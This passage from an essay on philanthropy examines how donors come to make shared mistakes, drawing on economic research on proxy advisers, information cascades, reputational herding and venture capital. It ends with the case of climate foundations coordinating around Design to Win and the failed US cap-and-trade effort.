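The table assumes that donors do research, but they also have to decide whether to do any. In *Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Malenko (2016) modelled that decision for shareholders. An odd number of shareholders vote on a proposal that is equally likely to help or harm the company. Each can pay for private research, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both, or do neither and vote at random. Nobody is biased, and the adviser sets its fee to maximise profit.

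A shareholder's vote affects the outcome only if the other votes split evenly. Suppose the other shareholders all either follow the adviser or vote at random, and advice costs the same as research. The shareholder then can't learn from an even split whether the adviser is right, so they buy whichever signal is more accurate. They would choose an adviser who is right 66% of the time over research that is right 65% of the time, however many others already follow the adviser. The company would gain more from another independent opinion, but the shareholder has no reason to take that into account.

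Malenko and Malenko's worked example has 35 shareholders. Each can do private research, which is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of what the proposal could add to each share. Without an adviser, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research. An adviser that is right more than about 64% of the time sets its fee so that no shareholder does research. But decisions are better than they would be without an adviser only if the adviser is right more than about 92% of the time.

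The adviser needs to be right 92% of the time partly because it charges a fee. It earns most by setting a high price and selling to a minority, which leaves everyone else voting at random. If advice were almost free, nearly everyone would follow it, and the paper's formulas imply that it would need to be right only about 79% of the time, which is how often the majority would be right with no adviser. A nonprofit that gives its recommendations away is closer to this case. But when research costs half as much, more shareholders do it, and the 79% rises to about 93%. A profit-maximising adviser then cannot improve decisions even if it is never wrong.

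The model fits donors imperfectly. A donor controls a grant outright, while a shareholder casts one vote among many, so a donor's own research affects the outcome more directly. Malenko and Malenko also point out that an adviser does no harm if its clients would not have done research anyway, and *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* makes the same argument about companies whose shareholders hold very small stakes. If the new donors from AI companies would otherwise choose almost at random, even a mediocre adviser helps them. The loss comes from donors who would have done their own research but follow the adviser instead.

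Advice can also prompt research. Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026), in *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*, add two assumptions: the company's board knows at least as much as any single shareholder, and shareholders receive the advice early enough to investigate afterwards. Without an adviser, shareholders approve whatever the board proposes. With one, a disagreement between board and adviser tells them which proposals deserve a closer look. (Wagner chaired a nonprofit proxy adviser until 2019.)

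For a donor, the board could be a second adviser. Suppose one adviser is right 85% of the time, the other 80%, and they err independently. They disagree on 29% of questions, and on those the better adviser is right only 59% of the time. Research that is right 70% of the time therefore helps when they disagree, although it would not help a donor who had only the better adviser. A donor who investigates only when the two disagree, and otherwise follows their shared answer, is right 88% of the time overall.

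Donors can investigate a disagreement with their adviser only if someone raises it. An adviser who argues against funding clean air may prompt a reply from people who work on it, but if the adviser never mentions clean air, donors see no disagreement.

### Investors who follow advice automatically

Many investors follow proxy advice without reviewing it. Matsusaka and Shu found that 16.5% of ISS's customers voted as it recommended more than 99% of the time. ECGI's 2026 blog post *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor* says that roughly 25% of mutual funds leave their voting entirely to ISS. This can be rational because a small fund's vote rarely decides anything, using an adviser helps the fund satisfy regulators, and the advice comes with a service that submits thousands of votes.

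Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* compares investors voting on the same proposals. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis the gap was 13 points. Convenience seems to explain part of this influence. Among investors who bought advice from both firms, those who used ISS's voting system agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. However, some may have picked the system of the adviser they already preferred.

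In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) studied 25,046 funds that used Glass Lewis's voting platform between 2011 and 2017. About 80% received advice based on their own voting policies instead of the standard recommendations. When the platform submitted a ballot automatically, it matched the standard advice about 95% of the time for funds without a custom policy and 75% for funds with one. Funds submitted 36% of ballots by hand, and those with custom policies shifted more of their attention to contentious meetings. Funds that vote automatically therefore don't always vote the same way, and automatic voting can free up time for the decisions that matter most.

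Custom advice mainly solves the problem of donors having different aims. An adviser can tailor recommendations to fifty donors' values and still give all fifty bad advice if the recommendations rely on the same flawed study. Donors who give to a pooled fund delegate their decisions, much like investors who automatically vote as a proxy adviser recommends.

### When a better shared ranking makes everyone worse off

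Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group can lose from sharing a more accurate source even if nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

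They proved that whenever two conditions hold, some algorithm exists that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both used their own evaluators:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in that same ranking.
- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

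The same thing can happen to two donors who each fund one of three projects, worth 10, 5 and 0. Suppose the donors' and the adviser's rankings follow the Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. If each wrongly ordered pair divides the likelihood by 2 for a donor and by 2.2 for the adviser, a donor puts the best project first 57% of the time and the adviser does so 60% of the time. The projects the donors fund are worth 12.39 in total on average if both use the adviser, and 12.41 if both judge alone. Yet neither will stop using the adviser, because a donor who judges alone while the other follows funds a project worth 6.14 on average, compared with 6.19 when both follow.

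The loss is tiny, and it occurs only if the adviser puts the best project first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a donor whose partner follows the adviser would rather judge alone, and above it both donors gain by sharing the adviser. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses, including one of about 4%. Their conditions for a loss don't always hold. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place in the ranking by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking does no harm. With 15 candidates and some kinds of error, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

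*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each participant picks the source that suits it best, the group still gets at least half the value it could have had, for any number of participants and sources. Roughly, this requires that every source be more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. It also assumes that no candidate has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that if some do, the best possible outcome can have positive value while the one participants reach has negative value. Some projects meant to reduce catastrophic risk may increase it, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

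Donors also differ from employers in that several can fund the same project. The result applies best when a project has room for only one funder, so the next donor has to move down the list.

### Influence that does not fade

Donors also talk to each other, often many times. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models people who start with independent estimates and repeatedly replace them with a weighted average of their contacts' opinions. A person's influence is the weight of their starting estimate in the final consensus. As the society grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

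Suppose every donor gives a weight of *a* to the adviser's opinion and the rest to the donors' average, while the adviser gives a weight of *b* to the donors' average and the rest to their own opinion. The adviser's influence *s* must then satisfy

s = a(1 − s) + (1 − b)s, which gives s = a/(a + b).

Under the formula, the adviser's influence does not depend on the number of donors. If *a* and *b* are both 20%, the adviser's starting estimate makes up half of the final consensus. Each donor gives the adviser only a fifth of the weight in any one round, but the adviser's opinion also reaches them through the other donors in later rounds. If the adviser listens to nobody, the consensus becomes the adviser's starting estimate. If the adviser raises *b* to 80%, the adviser's influence falls to 20%, which is better but still does not shrink as the group grows.

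An adviser's willingness to learn from donors matters as much as the donors' willingness to defer. Shu found that proxy advisers are more likely to change a recommendation after many investors have voted against it, but clients who follow recommendations automatically never give advisers that feedback. Golub and Jackson found that how quickly people agree has no bearing on whether they converge to the truth, so a quick consensus among donors is not evidence that they are right.

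Newcomers can add to an adviser's influence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, extends this kind of model to people who begin with no opinion. In the extended model, a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the subject through them. Whoever first briefs the new donors from AI companies could therefore shape their views for years.

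### Sharing evidence, conclusions and training

Donors can make correlated errors without losing information. If the nine donors gather evidence separately, share it and all adopt the view that most of it supports, each is right 90.1% of the time instead of 70%. Their errors are then perfectly correlated, but each donor is more accurate than the adviser who is right 85% of the time. However, all nine are wrong together 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.002% if they judge alone. They can reduce that risk by sharing the evidence but agreeing to keep some money in the less favoured approach. They also need to keep doing research, which each will be tempted to leave to the others.

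A conclusion carries less information than the evidence behind it. A donor who hears only that two advisers recommend against funding clean air work cannot tell whether they ran separate analyses or read the same discouraging pilot study. A donor who also saw the evidence could count that study once and check whether it was any good.

Mistakes that come from shared staff or training are harder to correct, because shared staff or training influences which questions people ask and what they accept as an answer. Two advisers who learned to value only projects with measurable results may exchange all their evidence on clean air and still agree to ignore it for the same bad reason.

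Two advisers who hire from the same circle count as somewhere between one and two independent advisers. Suppose each wrongly rejects a good approach 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, both reject it 2.3% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both reject it 6.8% of the time, and the pair counts as about 1.5 independent advisers. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but at 0.36 adding the second adviser still cuts the risk that every adviser rejects a good approach by more than half.

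The number of independent opinions a donor gets from several advisers also depends on the question. Two former colleagues who separately check a laboratory's references may judge its director's competence almost independently, but their views on whether vaccines matter more than clean air may count as little more than one opinion. When the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient, it gained an experienced grantmaker and perhaps some of Coefficient's assumptions. A donor choosing a second adviser could ask both advisers which approaches they have decided not to fund and why, then see how much their answers overlap.

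## Herding, and the evidence from venture capital

Herding means funding a project because others fund it, regardless of one's own evidence. Two donors can also choose the same project independently. They may have read the same trial results, or trained under the same people and learned to look for the same things. Economists have mainly studied herding among investors, whose deals and profits are easier to track than the results of grants.

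### Four causes of similar grants

Suppose Ana funds a vaccine laboratory in March and Ben funds it in June. They may both have read the same favourable report. Ben may instead have had doubts but taken Ana's grant as a sign that she knew something more, which is how an information cascade begins. He may work for a foundation and fear looking foolish as the only grantmaker to turn the laboratory down. Or both may be immunologists from the same university who tend to like vaccine projects.

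Two imaginary changes separate most of these causes: hiding Ana's grant from Ben, and letting Ben decide anonymously.

| Cause | Would hiding Ana's grant change Ben's decision? | Would anonymity change it? | Herding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same public evidence | No | No | No |
| Information cascade | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protecting a reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar backgrounds | No | No | No |

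Someone with different training would have to read the same report and judge whether it was as convincing as Ana and Ben thought, in order to separate the effect of public evidence from that of similar backgrounds. All four causes can produce a shared strategic mistake, but they need different remedies. For example, hiding earlier grants does not correct a flawed report that everyone has read.

*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) also discusses payoff interactions, in which one person's choice changes what the same choice is worth to others. A laboratory that needs $2 million to open is a better prospect for Ben once Ana has given $1 million. Ben then has a good reason to follow Ana that doesn't depend on what she knows.

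### How a cascade forms

The standard model of herding comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p. They can see all earlier decisions but not the signals behind them, and anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin.

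Suppose p = 0.7 and Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to fund a project. Ana decides first and follows her signal, so Ben can work out what it was. If Ben's signal agrees with Ana's, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ana and Ben both fund the project, and Carla is next. The chance of two grants is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595 if the project is good, and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195 if it is bad, so the two grants favour the project by about 3 to 1. If Carla's own signal is discouraging, it counts against the project by only 7 to 3, which leaves a 57% chance that the project is good. Carla therefore funds it whatever her signal, and the next donor learns nothing from her grant. That donor is in the same position as Carla and also funds the project, as does everyone after that.

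After two donors, there is a 59.5% chance of a cascade on the right choice, a 19.5% chance of one on the wrong choice, and a 21% chance that Ana and Ben have made opposite choices. In that last case their decisions cancel out and Carla starts afresh. Repeating this until a cascade begins gives

P(right cascade) = p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is 75.3% at p = 0.7. About a quarter of cascades therefore settle on the wrong choice. On average it takes only about 2.5 donors to start one, and the chance that ten donors pass without a cascade is about 0.04%.

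| Accuracy of each signal | Wrong cascade | Majority of nine independent donors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 24.7% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 0.1% |

Every donor in the model acts reasonably. A donor who joins a cascade late is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a donor judging alone. But the group is less accurate than it could be, because a hundred donors' evidence goes unused.

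Cascades are also fragile. After a hundred donors have joined, the odds that the project is good are still only 3 to 1, because the two grants that started the cascade were the last to carry any information. If someone then publishes a discouraging review that is as reliable as a single donor's signal, the odds drop to 1.3 to 1, and the next donor with discouraging evidence will decline. The review has this effect only if donors understand that the later grants added no information. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants treated overlapping messages as largely independent, and a donor who made that mistake would see a hundred grants as overwhelming evidence.

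Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with a world in which people can see each other's signals. People behave the same way in both worlds until a cascade would start. After that, if signals are visible, contrary evidence keeps accumulating and can eventually reverse the group's choice. Donors who publish their reasons for a grant, including their concerns, move closer to that world than donors who publish only the recipient and the amount.

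The model depends on some strong assumptions. Critics have argued that herds disappear when people can choose how much to invest, instead of just yes or no, or when they can observe market prices. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, showed that herds can survive both changes if investors choose when to act instead of moving in a fixed order. Still, the first criticism suggests that donors could use grant sizes as information. A grant of $50,000 and one of $2 million both count as "yes" in the simple model, but the amounts may indicate how confident each funder was.

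### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in a 1997 experiment. Participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one ball drawn from it, which indicated the right urn two times in three, and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made one possible, and some of them were on the wrong urn.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people reason as the theory says, and found little support for rational updating in an experiment. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. The two explanations are easy to confuse because they predict the same guess whenever someone's own signal agrees with the earlier choices.

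People who stick to their own signals help everyone who comes later. If Carla acts on a discouraging signal after Ana and Ben have both funded the project, she is right 43% of the time, compared with 57% if she follows them, but her refusal gives the next donor information. Cascades may therefore be less common among real people than among the rational people in the model. But experiments in which people guess about urns for a few hours are poor evidence of how often cascades occur among professional grantmakers, who have more reason to think that a respected colleague knows better.

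### Protecting a reputation

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) model managers who copy others even when they have substantive private information pointing the other way. Copying is bad for society but rational for managers who worry about how the labour market will judge them. The crucial assumption is that capable managers' evidence is correlated. They "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, while less capable managers observe unrelated noise.

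An example shows why this leads to copying. Ana and Ben are now grantmakers at different foundations, and each is equally likely to be capable or not. Capable grantmakers all receive the same signal, which is right 70% of the time. The others do no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows who is capable. Ana decides first. Ben's employer later learns whether the project was good and updates its opinion of Ben, assuming that both grantmakers followed their own evidence.

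| Result | Chance that Ben is capable |
|---|---|
| Both right | 64% |
| Both wrong | 53% |
| Ben right, Ana wrong | 47% |
| Ben wrong, Ana right | 20% |

Being wrong with Ana slightly improves Ben's reputation, because two people who make the same mistake may well have seen the same misleading evidence. Being right alone slightly lowers it, because the model assumes that capable grantmakers receive identical signals and so never disagree. This second effect would weaken if they sometimes saw different things. The model's main point is that being wrong alone is much worse for Ben's reputation than being wrong with Ana.

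If Ben's evidence conflicts with Ana's choice, the project is equally likely to be good or bad. Ben then gets an average rating of 58% if he copies Ana and 33% if he disagrees, so he copies her. Neither an employer who understands this nor anyone else learns anything from Ben's decision.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require the correlation except in special cases. Suppose capable grantmakers' signals are independent, and 55% of projects are good. Ben would reject a project if he had only his own discouraging signal. But if Ana has already funded it, her encouraging signal cancels his, the chance that the project is good returns to 55%, and Ben is more likely to look right if he funds it. A foundation therefore can't prevent this kind of copying just by promising to judge its staff on results and ignore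 what other foundations did. It would also have to give them credit for evidence against the popular choice.

### What investors' records show

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, most of which never make much money. Chicago Booth's *Insider Information Can Mislead Start-Up Investors* points out that a cascade can form when a founder approaches investors one by one. Showing that one has formed is much harder, because good companies also attract many investors.

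Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market*, looked for herding in China between 2001 and 2017. They adapted a measure from stock market research and scored 416 combinations of industry and quarter. The average score was 0.205, and they rejected the hypothesis that the true average was zero. That test is weak evidence of herding, because the measure evidently gives scores above zero even without herding. No score was below 0.169, although the sample included quarters in which an industry received a single investment from a single firm, which could not have been copying anyone else that quarter.

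Differences in herding scores between industries are more informative. Herding was higher in industries that the stock market valued highly, perhaps only because investors were responding to the same good news. It was lower in industries with more accumulated investment, which Zhang and colleagues used as a sign of how much information was available. An increase of one standard deviation in accumulated investment went with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in the herding score. This fits cascades better than common information, since investors should have less information in common when less is available.

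Among 1,665 exits, in which venture capitalists gave up their stakes, 59% were successful, meaning that the company went public or another company bought it. Success was less common where herding was higher, but herding didn't necessarily lower the success rate, because industries with little information may be harder for everyone to invest in. The controls for industry, quarter and the number of venture-backed companies going public in the industry account for some factors that could affect both herding and success, but not for news that investors shared and the researchers couldn't see.

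Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher reached the opposite conclusion about results in *Herd behaviour in buyout investments* (2020), a study of 878 buyout funds, which acquire established companies, usually with borrowed money. They tracked changes in the share of each fund's money in each industry and compared the direction of those changes with that of the largest quarter of funds. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. If the large funds move 10% of their money from retail to healthcare and a small fund moves 5% from retail to energy, the measure is 0.5, because both move money out of retail but into different industries.

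Buchner and colleagues calculated the herding measure twice, once for moves made in the same quarter as the large funds' and once for moves made a year later. An increase of one standard deviation in same-quarter herding was associated with annual returns 2.8% higher before fees, and the same increase in delayed herding with returns 4.7% higher. Both kinds were also associated with lower risk and were more common in downturns, when managers compete harder for new money and may be more afraid to stand out.

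The one-year delay improves on measures that only count similar deals, because it shows which funds invested first. It still can't distinguish a small fund that copied a large one from a small fund that reacted late to the same news. The higher returns don't settle this either. Buchner and colleagues thought skill was involved, since otherwise every fund would follow the largest ones and earn the same benefit.

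The same kind of measure produces a different result for mutual funds. In *Herd Behavior and Mutual Fund Performance*, Koch (2017) found a persistent group of funds that traded ahead of the rest and did well afterwards. Funds that traded with the crowd, or just after it, did not outperform. How well followers do seems to depend on the market, and perhaps on whether prices have already moved by the time they act.

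Online platforms provide better records because later backers can often see how much earlier ones have put in. *Herding behaviour in equity crowdfunding and P2P lending markets* (Tipaldi, Gallucci and Liñares-Zegarra, 2026) combined 30 studies and found herding overall, but its size varied widely and five of the 30 original estimates were negative. Studies that took account of competing offers found less herding than those that did not. Some apparent copying may therefore be people separately choosing the best offer available.

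The clearest evidence separating copying from common information comes from a website where people forecast companies' earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) tracked which forecasts users looked at before making their own. Users who saw more forecasts gave less weight to their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all the forecasts became less accurate. Since users who look at more forecasts may differ in other ways, Da and Huang also worked with the site to run experiments that restricted what some users could see. Forecasts made independently produced a more accurate average. Hiding other people's forecasts did not change anyone's access to company news, so shared news cannot explain the difference. Forecasting earnings is very different from choosing how to prevent a pandemic, but these experiments isolate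 the effect of seeing other people's judgments, which the investment studies do not.

Investors may also make similar deals because the companies seeking money imitate each other. Chahine and Daher (2025), in *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, found that American startups negotiated larger investments after their most successful peers raised large ones. The effect was stronger when the companies shared directors or investors. Grant applicants may likewise imitate proposals that recently won funding. Different foundations would then make similar grants because they received similar applications.

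### Partners who resemble each other

People with similar backgrounds can make the same mistakes without copying anyone. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) found in *The cost of friendship* that venture capitalists who shared an ethnic, educational or career background were more likely to invest together, and that the investments they made together were less likely to succeed. The drop in success was largest for early-stage companies, where investors have less hard evidence to go on.

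That could mean that similar partners choose worse companies, perhaps because they have the same blind spots or accept a weaker company for the pleasure of working together. But the tests by Gompers and colleagues pointed mostly to poor decisions after the investment. The study is therefore good evidence that similar people can manage a shared project badly, and weaker evidence that they choose the wrong projects. For donors, it is more relevant to a board that oversees a joint grant than to ten donors who separately overlook clean air.

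Familiarity can do similar harm. *Getting Tired of Your Friends* found that deeper relationships among the top 50 American venture capital firms led to worse exits, especially for deals made when the market was busy. Firms with deep relationships invested together less over time, and the poor results came before this decline, which suggests that the firms noticed something was wrong.

### When crowded markets are not a mistake

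Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, showed why a high failure rate among startups funded during an investment rush is not enough to establish herding. They followed 12,285 American startups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. They measured how hot the market was by counting how many other startups received their first investment in the same quarter.

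A startup's chance of going bankrupt rose from 20% if it was funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) to 35% if it was funded in a busy one (the 75th percentile). But among startups that eventually went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on that day. They also had more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. These results look more like those of riskier bets than of simply choosing worse companies, because worse companies should have been worth less even when they succeeded.

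Part of the pattern came from the same investors changing what they funded. The larger successes were concentrated among experienced investors. For inexperienced investors, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found no statistically significant difference in the value of successes between hot and cold markets, so some of them may have taken more risk for little extra reward.

Risky technologies might attract more money and also fail more often. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and university endowments often set a single budget for buyouts and venture capital, so money flows into both at once, even when startups have no better ideas than usual. The effects were larger with this method, which suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors more willing to experiment. The method works only if the money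 raised by buyout funds doesn't predict how risky new technologies will be two years later.

Their study doesn't rule out herding, because investors can copy one another's risky investments as easily as safe ones. It also doesn't show that hot markets make investments better on average. The share of startups that avoid bankruptcy falls from 80% to 65%, a drop of about 19%, while the successful ones are worth roughly 17% more. If the chance of going public fell by the same proportion as survival, the two effects would nearly cancel out, leaving a small loss. The study is good evidence against treating a wave of failures as proof of bad judgment, which matters for anyone who assesses a popular cause by counting its failed grants.

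Herding can also improve decisions. Khanna and Mathews (2011), in *Can herding improve investment decisions?*, modelled investors who decide in several stages and choose how much information to produce. In their model, herding on the initial decision can give the group better information overall and lead to better decisions.

A donor can have more reason to do research when another donor will follow. Suppose Ana is considering a $1 million grant, and $40,000 of research would reduce the chance of wasting it by three percentage points. The research would save $30,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If Ana knows that Ben will match the grant, the research would save $60,000 of their combined money on average, so it is worth doing if she cares about Ben's money as much as her own. Donors with a shared aim are more likely to care about each other's money in this way than competing investors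 are. But the benefit disappears if Ana assumes that Ben is doing the checking. Later grants should also depend on fresh evidence instead of repeating the first decision.

### How donors differ from investors

Donors meet several of the conditions for a cascade. Applicants often approach them one at a time, and later donors may know who has already given without knowing why. The first big difference from venture capital is that demand for a startup's shares can raise their price, so late investors get less for their money. Donors pay no higher price for joining late, although their money may do less good once a project has enough funding.

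Even for private investors, prices are a weak guide. *Why (Private) Investors are Herd Animals*, an investor's defence of the profession on nav.al, notes that public companies must disclose more than private ones, are easier to value and can be surer that money will be available later. An investor in a private company therefore has some good reasons to care who else is investing. A grantee that needs new grants every year is in much the same position as a private company, and a donor may sensibly avoid a project that no one else will support.

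Investors also see results, though these may take years. A startup eventually goes public, finds a buyer, struggles on or goes bankrupt, and these outcomes can end a cascade or a bad partnership. Donors to catastrophic risk work rarely see such clear results, so two foundations that make the same mistake about clean air could work together for decades without noticing it.

The rewards for being right alone differ even more between venture investors and donors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite Sequoia Capital, which put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion, while another well-known venture firm, Bessemer, passed up a chance to invest. A single success on that scale pays for many failures, which helps explain why some firms let one enthusiastic partner approve an early investment, as Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) found. A donor who funds a neglected way of preventing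 pandemics and turns out to be right earns no money and may never learn that it worked. If nobody can observe the success, it can't improve the donor's reputation, but the donor still risks looking foolish.

In other respects, donors are better placed than venture investors. Wealthy people who give away their own money have no employer to impress and no next fund to raise, so Scharfstein and Stein's model should apply less to them than to their staff and advisers. Donors who want the same outcome also have less reason than rival investors to keep evidence secret. For some donors, these advantages may outweigh the lack of prices and exits, but nobody has measured how much donors in this field herd.

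Foundations could test this with an experiment like the one on the forecasting website. They would hide the names of existing funders on a random half of applications, then compare approval rates for projects that already have well-known backers. If grantmakers approved such projects more often when they could see the names, the difference would show how much other funders' choices affect their own. Some of this influence might be reasonable, since a project with several funders is more likely to survive, so the foundations would need to tell grantmakers in both halves how much money each project had already secured. The experiment would not detect the effects of shared training or a flawed report everyone had read, because those would affect both halves equally.

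## Shared strategies in foundation collaboratives

Donors can herd without any agreement, but foundations also coordinate openly through collaboratives, which are groups of funders that agree to work together on a problem. Bridgespan's *Lessons in Funder Collaboration* sorts collaboratives by type, such as those that create a new organisation. Ordering them by how much judgment their members pool is more useful for studying shared mistakes.

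| Form | What members share | Main gain | What each member still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Evidence and plans | Less duplicated research | Everything |
| Aligning grants | A division of the work | Fewer gaps and overlaps | How to do its own part |
| Joint strategy | A view of which approaches work | Enough money for large projects, and expert analysis at a shared cost | Which grantees to support |
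| Pooled fund | One budget and usually one grantmaker | Specialist staff, and a single application for grantees | Whether to join or leave |

The gains from collaborating can be large. Larry Kramer, president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, explained in an article by Susan Drake Swift that the foundation sought partners on climate change because it could not do the work alone. Grantees also save time. If ten foundations each require a 40-hour application, a grantee spends 400 hours applying to all of them, but only 40 hours applying to their pooled fund.

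The risk of a shared mistake rises as members make more of their judgments together. If they only exchange information, one flawed study can mislead them all, but each has a chance to notice the flaw. Members with a joint strategy may choose different grantees and still all back the wrong approach. If they use a pooled fund and its staff misjudge a good project, the applicants can't go to another member for a second opinion.

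### Design to Win and ClimateWorks

Climate philanthropy is a well-documented case, because foundations have coordinated in it for decades and researchers have classified thousands of their grants. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, traced its history back to 1991, when three large foundations set up the Energy Foundation to make grants on their behalf, mainly for renewable energy and energy efficiency. Grantees liked being able to "shop at one source". Critics objected that foundations with different philosophies had handed their decisions to one staff. They also alleged that when grantees questioned the objectives, the staff warned them that they might lose their funding.

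Six foundations, including Hewlett, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Energy Foundation, sponsored *Design to Win* (2007), a plan for fighting global warming. California Environmental Associates, a consulting firm, wrote it after surveying the research and consulting more than 150 experts. The plan set a target of cutting annual emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030 and picked out projects that could deliver 11 billion of them. Climate philanthropy then totaled about $210 million a year, and the consultants asked for roughly $600 million a year more.

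A small circle of people wrote the plan, carried it out and benefited from it. Hal Harvey founded the Energy Foundation, moved to Hewlett, sat on the plan's steering committee and then became head of ClimateWorks, the foundation set up to carry out the plan. Heather Thompson, who led the project at the consulting firm, became a vice president there. One of the scientific advisers worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was later among the best-funded grantees. The plan's evidence that such grants work was a list of seven past successes, based on input from the Energy Foundation. These overlaps don't make the plan wrong, but consulting 150 experts can widen the evidence without adding many independent judges if a few people decide what to do with the answers.

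Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation launched ClimateWorks in 2008 with a pledge of more than $1 billion over five years. Hewlett committed $500 million, its largest grant ever, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) recounted that the pledge roughly doubled annual giving to reduce emissions. ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly to develop a strategy. The planners divided the work into a grid of six regions and five economic sectors, which staff called the "Sudoku", and estimated how much emissions could fall in each square.

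ClimateWorks pooled money from its three founders. Several other foundations joined the strategy by aligning their own grants with *Design to Win*.

### The money behind cap and trade

One of the alliance's main goals was a US cap-and-trade law, which would have limited the country's total emissions and let companies trade emission permits. California Environmental Associates treated a price on carbon in the United States and Europe as a question of "when" and "how", not "if".

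The consultants assigned only $60–70 million a year to getting carbon policies adopted around the world, about 11% of the $525–660 million that all their projects needed. They also warned that a carbon price would not be enough, because more than 30% of the essential emissions cuts would cost more than the likely price.

In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet (2011) classified 1,248 grants that nine aligned foundations made between 2008 and 2010. The grants totaled $368 million, or more than $560 million including estimates for years without public records.

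About $39 million went to work that included cap and trade, $32 million to work on an international agreement or other countries' policies, and $19 million to limiting coal power. Only $1.2 million, in five grants, went to promoting the government's role in developing new technology.

The $39 million is 11% of the total, which happens to match the plan's share for carbon policy. Nisbet thought the real amount was much larger, because grants worth $69 million mentioned climate policy and grants worth $55 million mentioned clean energy policy without naming a specific measure. If all of those grants supported cap and trade and none was counted twice, the share would be about 45%. The figures could also be too high, because Nisbet counted a grant's full value under every goal in its description.

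Just 25 organisations received $182 million, or 49% of the money, and 14 of them were leaders in the push for cap and trade. Funding was this concentrated even though each foundation made its own final decisions.

The shared plan does not explain everything the foundations neglected. California Environmental Associates had made capturing carbon from coal plants a priority, and had urged foundations not to neglect adaptation to a warmer climate, even though the plan did not cover it. Nisbet found that the foundations gave little money to either. Perhaps they read the plan selectively, to suit preferences they already shared. That would be harder to fix than a bad plan, since a better plan would not change how they read it.

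### Why the law failed

The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on one, and by August 2010 the effort had failed. The December 2009 international climate conference in Copenhagen also ended without a binding agreement.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed much of the cap-and-trade bill's failure on strategy. The main coalition behind the bill, the US Climate Action Partnership, joined environmental groups with large companies. It expected the companies to deliver Republican votes, which it needed because Democrats from fossil-fuel states would reliably vote against controls. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013) summarised her argument that the coalition focused on deals in Congress and neglected its political base.

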